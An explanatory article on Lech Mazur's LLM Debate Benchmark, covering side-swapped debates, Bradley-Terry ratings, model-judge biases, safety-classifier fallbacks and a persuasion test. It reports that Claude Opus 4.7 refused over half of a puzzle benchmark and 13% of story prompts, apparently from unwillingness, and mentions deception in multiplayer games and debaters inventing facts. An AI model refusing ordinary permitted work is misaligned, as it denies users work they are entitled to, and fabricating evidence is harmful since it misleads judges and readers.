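# Lech Mazur's LLM Debate Benchmark

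## What the benchmark is and how a debate runs

The LLM Debate Benchmark is a public ranking of language models by how well they argue against one another. Lech Mazur, an independent maker of AI tests, maintains it on the code-hosting site GitHub and first released it on 22 March 2026. Two models debate a statement, called the motion, which one model (PRO) defends and the other (CON) attacks. They then switch sides and debate the same motion again. Panels of other language models read each debate and decide who won, and Mazur turns the verdicts into ratings.

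A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to write replies to the text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A benchmark is a test run on many models under the same conditions so that people can compare their scores.

The first release ranked 21 models, and by 20 June 2026 the benchmark ranked 35. Outside trackers began listing it within days of its release. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a daily newsletter on leaderboard changes, included it on 26 March among that week's new benchmarks, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in first place.

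### Mazur and his other tests

In his AI Alignment Forum profile, Mazur describes himself as chief executive of the company Advameg and founder of the website city-data.com. He also lists a model for predicting COVID-19 cases by county and an AI assistant for composing melodies. In early 2024, in a comment on the forum about the release of Claude 3, he announced a benchmark built from Connections, the New York Times puzzle in which players sort sixteen words into four hidden groups. It used 267 puzzles, each presented with three different prompts and in both upper and lower case. Models had one attempt, compared with four for human players, and earned partial credit for an incomplete solution. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 31.0, and Llama 2 70B scored 3.5.

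Mazur has since replaced that test with a harder version, Extended NYT Connections, but the best models already score close to the maximum on it too. He reported scores of 94.0 for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and 96.8 for Gemini 3 Pro on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as zone411. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 at medium reasoning and only 32.8 with reasoning switched off, so an entry in one of Mazur's rankings is best read as a model at a particular setting.

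Several of the other benchmarks put models into social situations:

- PACT has them bargain and negotiate in conversation.
- The Elimination Game and Step Race are multiplayer games, played over many rounds, in which models can cooperate with or deceive one another.
- The sycophancy test checks whether a model simply agrees with whoever is telling the story. Mazur swaps the narrator's side, so that a model's own opinion about the dispute cannot pass for flattery.

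There are also tests of short-story writing and of position bias, and a Persuasion Benchmark that is separate from the debates.

Mazur runs new models through much of the set, and a model's results can vary widely between tests. The newsletter writer thezvi collected the scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*. The model refused more than half of the Connections questions and scored 90.9% on the rest, against 94.7% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It also refused 13% of the short-story prompts, although the stories it did write ranked second only to GPT-5.4's. On PACT it did about as well as Opus 4.6. Its debate score was the outlier, and was very good. Thezvi suggested that Opus 4.7 performs better the more worthwhile the task is, and is less willing to do puzzles. That is a guess from a handful of results, but if it is right, some of the gaps between models on these tests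 reflect willingness as much as skill.

### Why debate

A program can grade a model's answer to a Connections puzzle by comparing it with an answer key, and the model never has to explain its answer. Much of what people want from a language model can't be checked this way. Someone who asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre will get a fluent case for or against, which may rest on a weak claim that the reader never thinks to question.

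In a debate, a model must defend its claims after another model has read and attacked them, so a good opening is not enough. If it has overstated a fact, it must correct the claim, withdraw it, or risk the judges noticing the problem. A debate therefore tests abilities that a single answer barely shows, such as identifying the most important objection and staying consistent from the first turn to the last.

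Debate also has a practical advantage over tests with an answer key, which stop separating the best models once they all score in the nineties. Debaters face each other, so opponents get stronger as models improve, and scores don't reach a ceiling in the same way.

The drawback is that debate motions have no answer key, so the benchmark relies on the opinions of model judges to decide who won.

The early results suggest that debate tests something different from puzzle-solving. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which led the debate ranking in late March, had scored 57.6 on Extended NYT Connections when zone411 tested it with a moderate allowance for reasoning, while GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 at medium. The comparison is not exact, because the Sonnet that led the debates was running at a high reasoning setting, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirty points.

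### The motions

Mazur's bank holds 683 motions, which he divides into empirical, normative and mixed. An empirical motion is about what is true, such as whether a policy reduced crime. A normative motion is about what people should do or value, so two debaters could agree on every fact and still disagree about it. Mixed motions need both kinds of argument.

The matchup described below is about the sale of location data, which raises questions of both fact and value. Phones record where their owners go, and companies buy and sell those records. The factual questions are how often this trade harms people and whether a buyer can identify a supposedly anonymous person. The value question is how much privacy should count against the commercial and public uses of the data. A debater who argues only from statistics or only from principle leaves one kind of question to the opponent.

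The type of motion also affects what a win means. On an empirical motion, one side may be right, which puts the model arguing the other side at a disadvantage. That model can still win if the judges think it made the better case, so a win doesn't show that the winner's position is true.

### The ten turns

Each debate runs for ten turns. PRO starts with an opening that sets out the case for the motion, and CON finishes with a closing. In between, the debaters respond to each other and ask what Mazur calls "pressure questions".

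Debaters in a written debate can choose what to answer, and these questions make it harder to avoid a point. Suppose PRO claims that free buses would cut car traffic. CON might reply about cost and PRO about fairness, leaving the traffic claim unchallenged. But if CON asks which city saw its car traffic fall after making buses free, PRO has to name one, narrow the claim, or visibly dodge. The judges see the response, and CON can use it later.

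The speaking order gives each side an advantage. PRO gets to frame the issue first, and CON has the last turn, which PRO cannot answer. Which advantage is worth more probably varies with the motion and the judges.

### Why each pair debates twice

The two sides can be unequal in ways other than speaking order. Some motions are easier to defend than to attack, and the judges may lean towards one answer before they read the debate. A single debate between two models therefore couldn't show whether the winner argued better or was just lucky.

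So the models exchange sides and debate the motion again. The two debates together make up a side-swapped matchup, the unit from which Mazur builds the ratings. A little arithmetic shows what the swap achieves. Suppose that model A is better than model B by an amount *s*, and that holding the PRO side of this motion is worth an amount *b*. Then A's margin over B is

- *s* + *b* when A is PRO
- *s* − *b* when A is CON

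and the average of the two is *s*. With *s* = 1 and *b* = 3, A wins the first debate by 4 and loses the second by 2. Either result alone would mislead, one by flattering A and the other by naming the wrong winner. The average gives the true difference of 1.

Swapping sides fully cancels the advantage of a side only if that advantage is the same for both models, and it may not be. A model whose training has made it reluctant to argue for some position will do badly on that side, and if its opponent isn't similarly reluctant, the average will include the effect of that reluctance. Swapping also doesn't correct for one model knowing more about the subject, since it has that knowledge on both sides.

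### One matchup: the sale of location data

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 debated the location-data motion twice, switching sides for the rematch. GPT-5.4 won both debates and all four judge decisions, so drawing the harder side can't explain Sonnet's losses.

Yet Sonnet stood slightly higher than GPT-5.4 in the overall ranking.

The two results are compatible, because four decisions are weaker evidence than they seem, and a clean sweep is common even between closely ranked models. If two models were equally good, judges never called a draw, and the four decisions were independent, one model would win all four in one matchup out of eight. But judges who read the same debate see the same good answers and blunders, so they tend to agree. If they always agreed, only the two debates would be independent, and half of all matchups between equal models would end in a sweep. The true figure should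 be between an eighth and a half, or higher if one model is better on the topic, since both debates share it.

The matchup shows only that the judges preferred GPT-5.4 in these two debates on this motion. GPT-5.4 might have had a better command of privacy questions, or it might have found one strong line of attack that Sonnet failed to answer. Finding out which would take more matchups between the two models on other motions. Thirty-five models form 595 pairs, and with 683 motions that makes more than 400,000 possible side-swapped matchups.

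## How verdicts become ratings, and what the rankings show

Mazur's June 2026 ratings are based on 1,569 of those possible matchups, or 3,138 debates. That is less than 0.4% of the total, and an average of fewer than three matchups per pair of models. Models have therefore faced different opponents and debated different motions, and a fair ranking has to account for that.

### From verdicts to results

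After reading a debate, a model judge names a winner and gives a signed margin, an estimate of how far that side won. The margin is positive if one debater won and negative if the other did. The decisions on a matchup's two debates together determine whether one model wins the matchup or the two tie.

Mazur's judges compare the two debaters instead of giving each a mark out of ten. This removes most of the problem of judges differing in strictness, because a harsh judge is harsh to both debaters. With marks, a seven from one judge may mean the same as an eight from another. Ranking models by their average mark would also favor those that happened to draw weak opponents, since a mediocre case looks good when nobody finds its flaw.

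The ratings have to account for the strength of each model's opponents, which a simple count of wins ignores. A model that wins 70% of its matchups against the bottom half of the table may be worse than one that wins half of its matchups against the top five.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard method for this in 1952. It gives every competitor a single positive number, its strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

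P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A model three times as strong as its opponent wins three times out of four. These ratios multiply along a chain of opponents, so the method can compare models that have never debated each other. If A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C three times out of four, then A is nine times as strong as C and should beat it nine times out of ten.

Rankings usually show the logarithm of the strength, so that equal gaps mean equal odds anywhere in the table. On the scale familiar from chess, where *d* is A's rating minus B's, the formula becomes

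P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A computer finds the ratings by searching for the numbers that make the actual results most probable. With these ratings, the formula predicts as many wins for each model, given the opponents it faced, as the model actually had. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once, so the order of play doesn't affect it, unlike Elo chess ratings, which use the same curve but change after every game.

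The 400 is a convention, and the percentages below assume that Mazur's ratings use it. A different number would change every percentage but not the order of the models.

| Comparison, June 2026 | Gap in points | Higher-rated model's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, with and without reasoning | 10 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without reasoning | 19 | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning | 56 | 58% |
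| First place and second place | 64 | 59% |
| First place and last place | 679 | 98% |

Only the gaps between ratings affect predictions, so adding 100 points to every model's rating wouldn't change any prediction. When ratings are anchored to the pool's average, as they often are, they also depend on which models are in the pool. For example, three models might be rated 1600, 1500 and 1400, with the average fixed at 1500. If a fourth model joins 200 points below the weakest, all four ratings must rise by 75 to bring the average back to 1500. The leader is now rated 1675, though it argues no better than before. A rating from March therefore can't be compared directly with one from June.

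The method also assumes that one number is enough to describe a debater. Models may form a circle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, perhaps because each has a weakness that only one of the others exploits. Bradley-Terry ratings average over such patterns, which hides them. Sonnet 4.6 could therefore rank above GPT-5.4 overall even if GPT-5.4 was better at debating privacy.

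### How ties count

The basic formula doesn't account for ties. The most common fix is to count a tie as half a win for each model, in which case the percentages in the table are expected scores rather than chances of winning outright. Other versions of the method estimate the probability of a tie separately.

The choice matters a great deal for a model that never loses, but hardly at all for one with a mixed record. If a model has only wins, the fit has no finite rating for it, because a higher rating always makes the results slightly more probable. A few ties counted as half-wins are enough to keep the rating finite.

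Claude Opus 4.7 came close to this situation in April 2026, with 51 wins, 4 ties and no losses. With each tie counted as half a win, it scored 53 out of 55. If its opponents had all been equally strong, that score would put it about 570 points above them. In June it stood only 615 points above the last model in the table, and its opponents can't all have been as weak as that model. Either its later results were worse, or Mazur's method limits extreme ratings. Many implementations do this deliberately, for instance by adding a few imaginary ties to every model's record, because a short run of wins is poor evidence that a model is almost unbeatable.

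### How precise the ratings are

Mazur gives each rating a 95% interval, a range calculated so that about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true value if the method's assumptions held. The width depends heavily on how many matchups a model has had. In June, one model had 16 matchups and another had 138, with an average of about 90 per model.

As a rough estimate, a model's rating would be uncertain by about 170 points in either direction after 16 matchups and by about 58 after 138. This assumes that the model meets only evenly matched opponents whose strength is already known, and that each matchup is an independent win or loss. Mazur's intervals may be wider or narrower, depending on how he treats ties and margins, but quadrupling the number of matchups should still only halve the uncertainty.

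By the same arithmetic, the gap between two models with 90 matchups each would be uncertain by about 100 points. That is more than the June gap between first and second, so the order of neighbouring models may be due to luck. The difference between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large for that.

More debates can't fix every kind of error. If the judges all prefer a certain style, more debates will make the ratings more precise, but the ratings will still reflect that preference.

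### Who has led

All three leaders so far have come from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked first in late March 2026, had a rating of 1617.5, according to the *AI Benchmark Digest*.

Opus 4.7 took the lead in April. Anthropic released it on 16 April, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its unbeaten record over 55 matchups is the most striking result in the benchmark's history, and luck is a poor explanation for it. A model with a true loss rate of one matchup in twenty would go unbeaten through 55 only about 6% of the time. Still, the record is better evidence that Opus 4.7 was stronger than the opponents it met that month than of how far ahead it is of the next strong model. Measuring that gap would take repeated matchups between the two.

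By 20 June, Claude Fable 5 ranked first among 35 models, with a rating of 1767.8. Opus 4.7 was second with 1703.9, and the last model had 1088.5. Fable 5 had come out on 9 June, so it had had at most eleven days to build a record. Its lead over Opus 4.7 corresponds to winning about six in ten matchups between them.

This ranking predates the models of autumn 2026. On 6 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the top three places on the main index in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, which tests models on work such as finance and software. None of them is in the June debate table. The field has moved fast. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports that the model ranked 3rd of 176 at release on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, and has since dropped to 30th of 240.

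Filling in the missing debate ratings from such an index would be risky. Epoch gives Opus 4.7 a score of 157, below the 160 it gives an OpenAI model released six weeks earlier, yet no opponent had beaten Opus 4.7 in a debate matchup.

### Reasoning makes little difference

Many current models can reason in text the reader doesn't see before they reply, and users can often adjust this reasoning or switch it off. Mazur has entered some models both with and without it. These pairs are the closest the benchmark comes to a controlled experiment, because the underlying model is the same.

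The gaps are small enough that, by the rough calculation above, each could be due to chance. In June the two versions of Grok 4.20 (from Elon Musk's company xAI) were about 10 points apart, and those of Sonnet 4.6 about 19. The largest gap, 56 points for GPT-5.4, corresponds to a 58% chance that the higher-rated version wins.

On Mazur's Connections puzzles, by contrast, switching reasoning off cut GPT-5.4's score by almost two thirds. One plausible explanation for the difference is that a model can do its thinking in the debate itself, since it writes out its argument in full, sees the objections and has several more turns to answer them. A puzzle allows only one attempt, so a model that can't test possible groupings first has to commit to its first idea. Another possibility is that reasoning improves the debate arguments in ways that judges don't reward, such as avoiding a subtle error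 that the opponent would have missed anyway.

The result matters in practice to anyone choosing a model to argue a case, because hidden reasoning takes time and providers generally charge for it.

### Cost, blocked replies and failed debates

Mazur reports what each model costs per debate, but cost doesn't affect the main rating. That cost depends on how much a model reads as well as how much it writes. A model has to read everything said so far before each new turn, so the amount it reads grows much faster than the amount it writes.

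Fable 5's launch price was $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, a token being a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. In a debate where the speakers alternate and every turn is 700 tokens long, PRO would write 3,500 tokens, for about 18 cents, and read 14,000, for another 14 cents. CON would read more because it always speaks second. At these lengths, a full matchup would cost well under a dollar for each debater, before the added cost of hidden reasoning and judging, but Mazur has run more than 1,500 matchups.

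He also tracks content blocks, where a provider's safety filter stops a reply, and debates that fail for other reasons. These don't change the main rating either. A failed debate gives no evidence of how well a model argues, and counting it as a loss would mix that skill with how reliably the model finishes debates. But the rating then describes only the debates that a model finishes. If filters block a fifth of the matchups a model starts and it wins 70% of the rest, it wins 56% of all the matchups it starts.

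Blocks are also unlikely to be spread evenly across the motions. A filter that reacts to talk of disease or hacking will remove debates on those subjects, so the model's rating will be based on the remaining motions. This could raise or lower the rating, depending on how well the model would have debated the missing topics.

### The trouble with testing Fable 5

All of this bears on Fable 5, the model in first place. Anthropic used separate programs called classifiers to screen its prompts for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that most independent testers used the programming interface, where a flagged prompt produced a refusal unless the tester had switched on a fallback to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts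 in Fable 5's place.

Testers scored the fallback answers differently. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, found that Opus 4.8 had answered roughly 8% of the tasks, and included those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published two sets of results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when fallback answers were included, but 94th with 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks, the evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks and gave separate pass rates of 22.8% for the tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% for those Opus 4.8 took over.

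Fable 5's debate rating can't have collapsed the way its GPQA score did, because a blocked debate doesn't count as a loss. But what it measures depends on whether the fallback was on. If the fallback was off, Fable 5's record would lack some debates on sensitive subjects. If it was on, Opus 4.8 may have written some of the speeches, and if Opus 4.8 is the weaker debater, the rating understates what Fable 5 can do alone. The classifier is more likely to be triggered in a debate than by a single question, because each debater speaks several times and an opponent's remark about viruses could trigger it even if Fable 5 had avoided the subject.

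The names in a ranking don't always show whether a model ran with a fallback. The 11 June issue of the *AI Benchmark Digest* included "Opus 4.8 Fallback" in Fable 5's entry on a test of professional tasks, but listed it as "Claude Fable 5 (High)" in first place on PACT, Mazur's bargaining test. "High" is the reasoning setting, and that name doesn't mention fallback. A reader would need a log of which model wrote each turn to separate Fable 5's own debating from any help by Opus 4.8.

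## How far the model judges can be trusted

Every rating in the table, including Fable 5's, depends on the opinions of other language models. Three models from different families (a family is one company's line of models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT) read each finished debate. Each judge picks a winner and a margin, and gives diagnostic scores for particular qualities of the debating.

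### The panel

In June 2026 Mazur chose the judges from a roster of six models, each from a different family. No model may judge a debate that involves its own family. Since a debate involves at most two families, at least four models are always eligible for the three-judge panel, and at least five are eligible when two Claude models debate each other.

The rule leaves only four judges to choose from when both debaters' families are on the roster. If Mazur picks evenly among them, each sits on three out of every four panels. A single model that judges debates unusually could then affect most of the matchups between two leading companies.

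The published record doesn't quite fit a panel of three judges. Mazur's worked examples show two judges per debate, which is why the location-data matchup had only four decisions. But the June figures give 9,990 decisions for 3,138 debates, or about 3.2 each. That is 576 more than three per debate would give, so some debates must have had at least four. Mazur may have started with two judges and later sent some debates to extra ones, for instance when the roster changed. That would explain both the examples and the June figures, but it is a guess, and the examples may show only part of a panel. The number of judges matters a little because two can disagree and leave no majority, which can't happen with three if each picks a winner.

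### What agreement can show

Mazur checks the judges mainly by measuring how often two judges of the same matchup pick the same winner. They agree 58% of the time if a tie counts as a verdict, and 85% of the time if ties are left out.

The difference suggests that judges' disagreements are mostly about whether either model won, rather than which one did. Suppose each judge independently called 20% of matchups ties. In 32% of matchups, one judge would then call a tie while the other picked a winner. In about 10%, the two would pick different winners. They would agree in the remaining 58%, which is the figure Mazur reports.

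The 85% agreement rate is an average over easy and hard matchups. Almost any judge can tell the first model in the table from the last, but the order of the top few models depends on close matchups, where agreement is probably lower.

Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy unless the judges make their mistakes independently. If they did, each would have to be right about 92% of the time for two to agree 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 0.85). But language models learn from much of the same text, and companies train them in similar ways, so they may well make the same mistakes. For example, if every judge chose the debater that wrote more, they would agree perfectly, but the ranking would measure length.

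The judges agree less about how much a side won by. The correlation between two judges' signed margins is 0.43, where 1 means they rise and fall together exactly and 0 means no relation. One judge's margins therefore account for only about 18% (0.43 squared) of the variation in another's. Averages are more consistent. By the standard formula for combining raters, the average margins of two separate three-judge panels would correlate at about 0.69. Here too, a preference shared by the judges would raise the correlation without making the margins more accurate.

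Another check, presented-side bias, measures how far verdicts lean towards one of the two sides as presented to the judge. Mazur reports 0.156, where zero means no lean. If that is the gap between the two sides' win rates, the favoured side wins about 58% of debates between equal models. This does little harm because each model argues each side once. Between equal models, it would raise the share of matchups in which each model wins one debate from 50% to about 51%. The lean may not be the judges' fault, since one side may have the easier task.

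Mazur measured the effect of presentation order more directly in a separate test, reported on X (@LechMazur, 2026). Judge models compared two lightly edited versions of the same story, then compared them again in the opposite order. When it made a definite choice both times, the median model switched stories in 45% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. GPT-5.4 switched in 66% because it kept choosing the story in the same position. On average, the models picked the story they saw first 63% of the time. Two versions of one story differ far less than two debaters usually do, so these numbers are close to a worst case, but they are a reason for caution about verdicts in close debates.

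### Model judges and human judges

Comparing models' verdicts with people's can reveal errors that the models share. An early attempt, *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024), closely resembles Mazur's benchmark. Nine models debated 25 topics in pairs, twice per topic with the sides swapped. GPT-4 judged the debates, and a model won a topic only if it won both debates.

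The resulting ranking was close to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The two rankings differed in the order of three of the 36 possible pairs of the nine models. That share, 0.0833, is the normalised Kendall distance between the rankings.

Three student volunteers also judged 50 debates each between two sizes of Llama 2, a model from Meta. They agreed with GPT-4's verdicts on 43, 41 and 38 of them. The agreement is good, but the nine models ranged from a small Llama 2 to GPT-4, which was far ahead of the rest. Such a wide range of models is much easier to rank than the top of Mazur's table.

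*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) made a more careful comparison, using 631 opening speeches of about 600 words each. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and older computer systems produced the rest, sometimes by stringing together arguments that people had written. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening for its side. The study then had 23 language models rate the speeches in the same way.

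Some of the models agreed with a human rater at least as often as human raters agreed with each other. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did consistently worse. OpenAI's o3, one of the most advanced models in the study, also did poorly, so size wasn't the only factor.

Even the judges that ranked the speeches much as people did used the rating scale differently. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts about 4 on average, as people did, but it gave speeches by GPT-2, a primitive predecessor of ChatGPT, about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. If Mazur's judges also exaggerate the gap between good and bad debating, the models could be in the right order, but with margins, and perhaps differences between ratings, that are too large.

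The study's judges are older than the models in Mazur's table, so current judges may do better. The study also covered only opening speeches, whereas a judge of a ten-turn debate has to notice whether an objection from the third turn was ever answered.

### Judging without an answer key

A judge that agrees with people can still be wrong, because people also fall for fluent answers that are wrong. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tested model judges on five benchmarks that have answer keys. Between 10 and 27 models answered each set of questions in their own words. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, then read pairs of answers without seeing the key and chose the one it judged more likely to be correct. Remeli and Hardt fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to its choices and compared the resulting ranking with the models' actual accuracy.

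The match was close, with only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order on four of the benchmarks. The share was 20% on the fifth, a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, of which the judge could answer only 4.9%. When the same judge instead marked each answer right or wrong separately, the share rose to 38.2%. These results are encouraging for Mazur's method, which also relies on comparisons, because they suggest that a judge can rank models on questions it can't answer.

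It is less clear that the result carries over to debates. In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose between them on something other than correctness. Remeli and Hardt identified one such cue, which they call echo, where a model fails to stop after its final answer and starts repeating itself. In an experiment with o3 as the judge, adding echo to an answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When exactly one of the two answers was right, adding echo had no clear effect.

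Many of Mazur's debates are more like the first kind of comparison. A normative motion may have no right answer, and because the models swap sides, neither has the better position throughout. The judges must therefore decide on the quality of the arguments, or on whatever they perceive as quality.

Superficial cues don't necessarily spoil a ranking. Remeli and Hardt ranked models using only pairs of answers that were both right or both wrong, and still put just 16% of model pairs in the wrong order. This worked only because models that ramble also tend to make more mistakes. The strongest debaters presumably don't ramble, so judges may rely on other cues to compare them, and nobody has shown that those cues go with better arguments. Remeli and Hardt also leave open what happens if a company trains a model specifically to win comparisons.

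False claims can also mislead Mazur's judges, who read the transcript without anyone fact-checking it. If a debater cites a study that doesn't exist, the opponent may expose it by asking for details, but if the opponent doesn't challenge it, the judges may count it as evidence. Moniri and colleagues warned in 2024 that a judge that can't assess factual accuracy will reward the model that seems more factual.

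Elasky and Nakasako found something similar in debates on coding and reasoning problems, where weaker models judged stronger ones. When both debaters were wrong, the judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and reading the debate made this worse. Judges who saw only the debaters' answers did as well as those who also read the arguments, or better. Unlike those problems, many of Mazur's motions have no correct answer, but the empirical ones still depend on facts. A debater that invents convincing facts could therefore have an advantage over one that admits the evidence is thin.

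### What could explain the Claude lead

All three leaders so far have been Claude models. They may be the best debaters, but each of the known weaknesses of model judges could also have helped them.

Judges' favouritism towards models from their own family is the easiest bias to deal with, because no Claude model judges a debate that includes a Claude model. The 2024 study had no such rule, and GPT-4 came first in a tournament that it judged itself. That alone doesn't discredit the result, since GPT-4 still beat Llama-2-13b on 21 topics to none when Moniri and colleagues repeated Llama-2-13b's debates using Llama-3-70b as the judge.

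Only one of Llama-2-13b's results reversed under the new judge, Llama-3-70b. Mixtral had beaten Llama-2-13b by five topics to none with GPT-4 as judge, but lost by eight to four with Llama-3-70b. The reversal favoured a model from the new judge's own family. A single case could be chance, but Mazur's rule is meant to prevent this kind of result.

However, the rule is based on which company made a model, so it would miss subtler favouritism. A judge from another company may have been trained partly on text that Claude wrote, and so prefer Claude's style. Claude judges can also affect how other companies' models rank against each other, though they can't add to a Claude model's wins.

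Length is a possible factor for at least one of the leaders. thezvi complained that Opus 4.7 sometimes goes on longer than necessary. In a debate, a longer speech has room for more evidence and leaves the opponent with more to answer, so judges might reward it for good reasons or bad ones. The Bradley-Terry formula can be extended to find out how much length matters. With the models' strengths written as *θ*, and *x* as the amount by which A's speeches are longer than B's, it becomes

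P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*θ*_B − *θ*_A − *w* · *x*))

The fit then estimates *w*, the effect of length, along with the strengths. If the Claude models' ratings fell sharply after this correction, length would explain a good part of their lead. Remeli and Hardt corrected their own rankings in this way for length, formatting and family favouritism, and the rankings barely changed. That is mildly reassuring, but their tests had correct answers. The correction can also remove too much. If better debaters write longer speeches because they have more to say, the fit will count some of their skill as an effect of length.

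A bias toward a particular writing style is the hardest to rule out. Models from one company tend to write alike, so if judges from other companies like the way Claude writes, Claude models will benefit and the family rule won't prevent it. Sternlicht and colleagues saw a similar preference. They had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches, and five model judges, including ones from Anthropic and Meta, all rated them above the human experts' speeches. The GPT-4.1 speeches had neat paragraphs, three arguments and a summary, while the experts' were transcripts of people talking. The judges may have been rewarding that tidiness, but nobody collected human ratings of the GPT-4.1 speeches for comparison.

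Human judges can also rate polish and substance differently. In *This House Debates AI*, human raters of 100 debates scored a Llama model above experienced debaters on clarity and confidence, but level with them on most measures of substance.

The models that judges rate most entertaining are mostly the ones at the top of Mazur's ranking. Judges may be giving wins to lively writing, or more capable models may be better at both arguing and writing. A sharp rebuttal is also more fun to read than a weak one. There may be a halo effect too, with judges rating the winner higher on everything else once they have decided who won. One set of judges could score entertainment without naming a winner, while another set judged the same debates rewritten in plain, uniform prose. If the Claude models won as often in the plain versions, style would be very unlikely to explain their lead.

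Human voters also like Claude's answers. Opus 4.7 ranked first on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), both overall and on expert questions, according to results quoted by thezvi. Its debate record is therefore unlikely to be purely a quirk of model judges. But Arena's voters mostly aren't judging debates, and style can sway them too.

### Noise or bias

People also disagree about whether model judges are good enough for tests other than debates. In April 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick objected to GDPval-AA, a test of work tasks from 44 occupations, because Google's Gemini 3.1 judges the results, and argued that good data requires paying for real judges. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, replied that the test was "noisy but fine".

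Mowshowitz is right if the judge's errors are random, but Mollick's objection is stronger if they all lean the same way, because more verdicts won't correct them. Mazur's benchmark is better protected than a test with one judge, because it uses several and doesn't let them judge models from their own families. That reduces noise and removes the most obvious bias, but a preference shared by all six judges would remain.

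Human verdicts would be the most direct way to look for such a preference, and even a small number would be informative. The three students in 2024 read only 50 debates each. Repeating the exercise with debates between Fable 5 and its closest rivals from other companies would be a much harder test. If people picked the Claude model clearly less often than the panel did, the panel would more likely be the one that was wrong about which model human readers think argues better.

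## Whether a high rating means a persuasive model

A panel of people could show which model human readers think argues better, but not whether that model changes anyone's mind. Someone who opposes banning cars from a city centre can decide that the side defending the ban made the better case and still oppose the ban. A debater who loses badly may also change a reader's mind by raising one problem the reader had never considered.

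Mazur calculates the debate ratings from verdicts, so they do not measure persuasion. They do not include stance shift, which is the change in a listener's stated position between the start and end of a conversation. The debaters also cannot persuade each other, since each must defend its assigned side to the end.

### Mazur's Persuasion Benchmark

Mazur measures stance shift in a separate test, the Persuasion Benchmark. One model, the persuader, tries to move another, the target, towards one side of a topic:

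1. The target answers three hidden probes, which are questions about its position that the persuader doesn't see. Its answers are on a scale from −3 (firmly against) to 3 (firmly in favour).
2. The two models talk for eight turns.
3. The target answers three hidden probes again.

The stance shift is the target's average answer after the conversation minus its average answer before. Suppose the persuader argues in favour, and the target answers −2, −1 and −2 before and −1, 0 and −1 after. The average rises from −1.67 to −0.67, a shift of one point. Three probes give a steadier result than one, because a model may answer the same question slightly differently each time.

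Persuaders argue both sides of 15 topics, which matters because the scale limits how far a target can move. A target that starts at 2 can move only one point further in favour, but five points against. A persuader that always argued for what its targets already believed would look weak even if it were very persuasive.

An early snapshot of the benchmark covered 15 models, 15 topics and 6,296 conversations. If each model tried to persuade each of the other 14 on both sides of every topic, there would be 15 × 14 × 15 × 2 = 6,300 conversations, so Mazur seems to have run every combination and lost only four. A plain average of the stance shifts each persuader produced is therefore close to a fair comparison, without the statistical model that the debates need. However, the 15 topics cover a narrower range of subjects than the debate benchmark's 683 motions.

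Every model also serves as a target, so the same conversations show which models are hard to persuade. Resistance is harder to interpret than persuasiveness, because a target that barely shifts may have good reasons for its position or may be ignoring good arguments.

Claude Opus 4.7 was added after that snapshot and took first place. In a post that thezvi quotes, Mazur called it the "clear #1" and an improvement on Opus 4.6. So in April 2026 the same model led both the debates and the persuasion test.

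### How closely the two rankings agree

Thirteen models appear in both the persuasion snapshot and a snapshot of the debate ranking. The usual way to compare two rankings is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. With *d* as the gap between a model's places in the two rankings, and *n* as the number of models, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

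The squared gaps add up to 52, so the correlation is 1 − 312/2184, or about 0.86. A typical model's two ranks differ by about two places. With only thirteen models, the data are compatible with a true correlation from about 0.6 to 0.95, by a standard approximation.

ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro fit the pattern least well, but each model's places in the two rankings still differ by at most six, because a single gap of seven would push the total above 52. These models may really be better at one skill than the other. For instance, a model might rebut an opponent well but miss what a listener cares about. Chance is just as plausible, because the debate ratings are so uncertain. Testing both models again on new topics would help to tell these explanations apart.

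The correlation is strong, but I would expect a strong correlation between almost any two tests of conversation.

 

The thirteen models vary widely in ability, and a model with good reading comprehension, broad knowledge and clear writing will tend to do well at both debating and persuading. The two rankings could agree much less among the best few models, which are similar in ability. The snapshots also come from different dates, and a model's place can change as Mazur adds debates and models.

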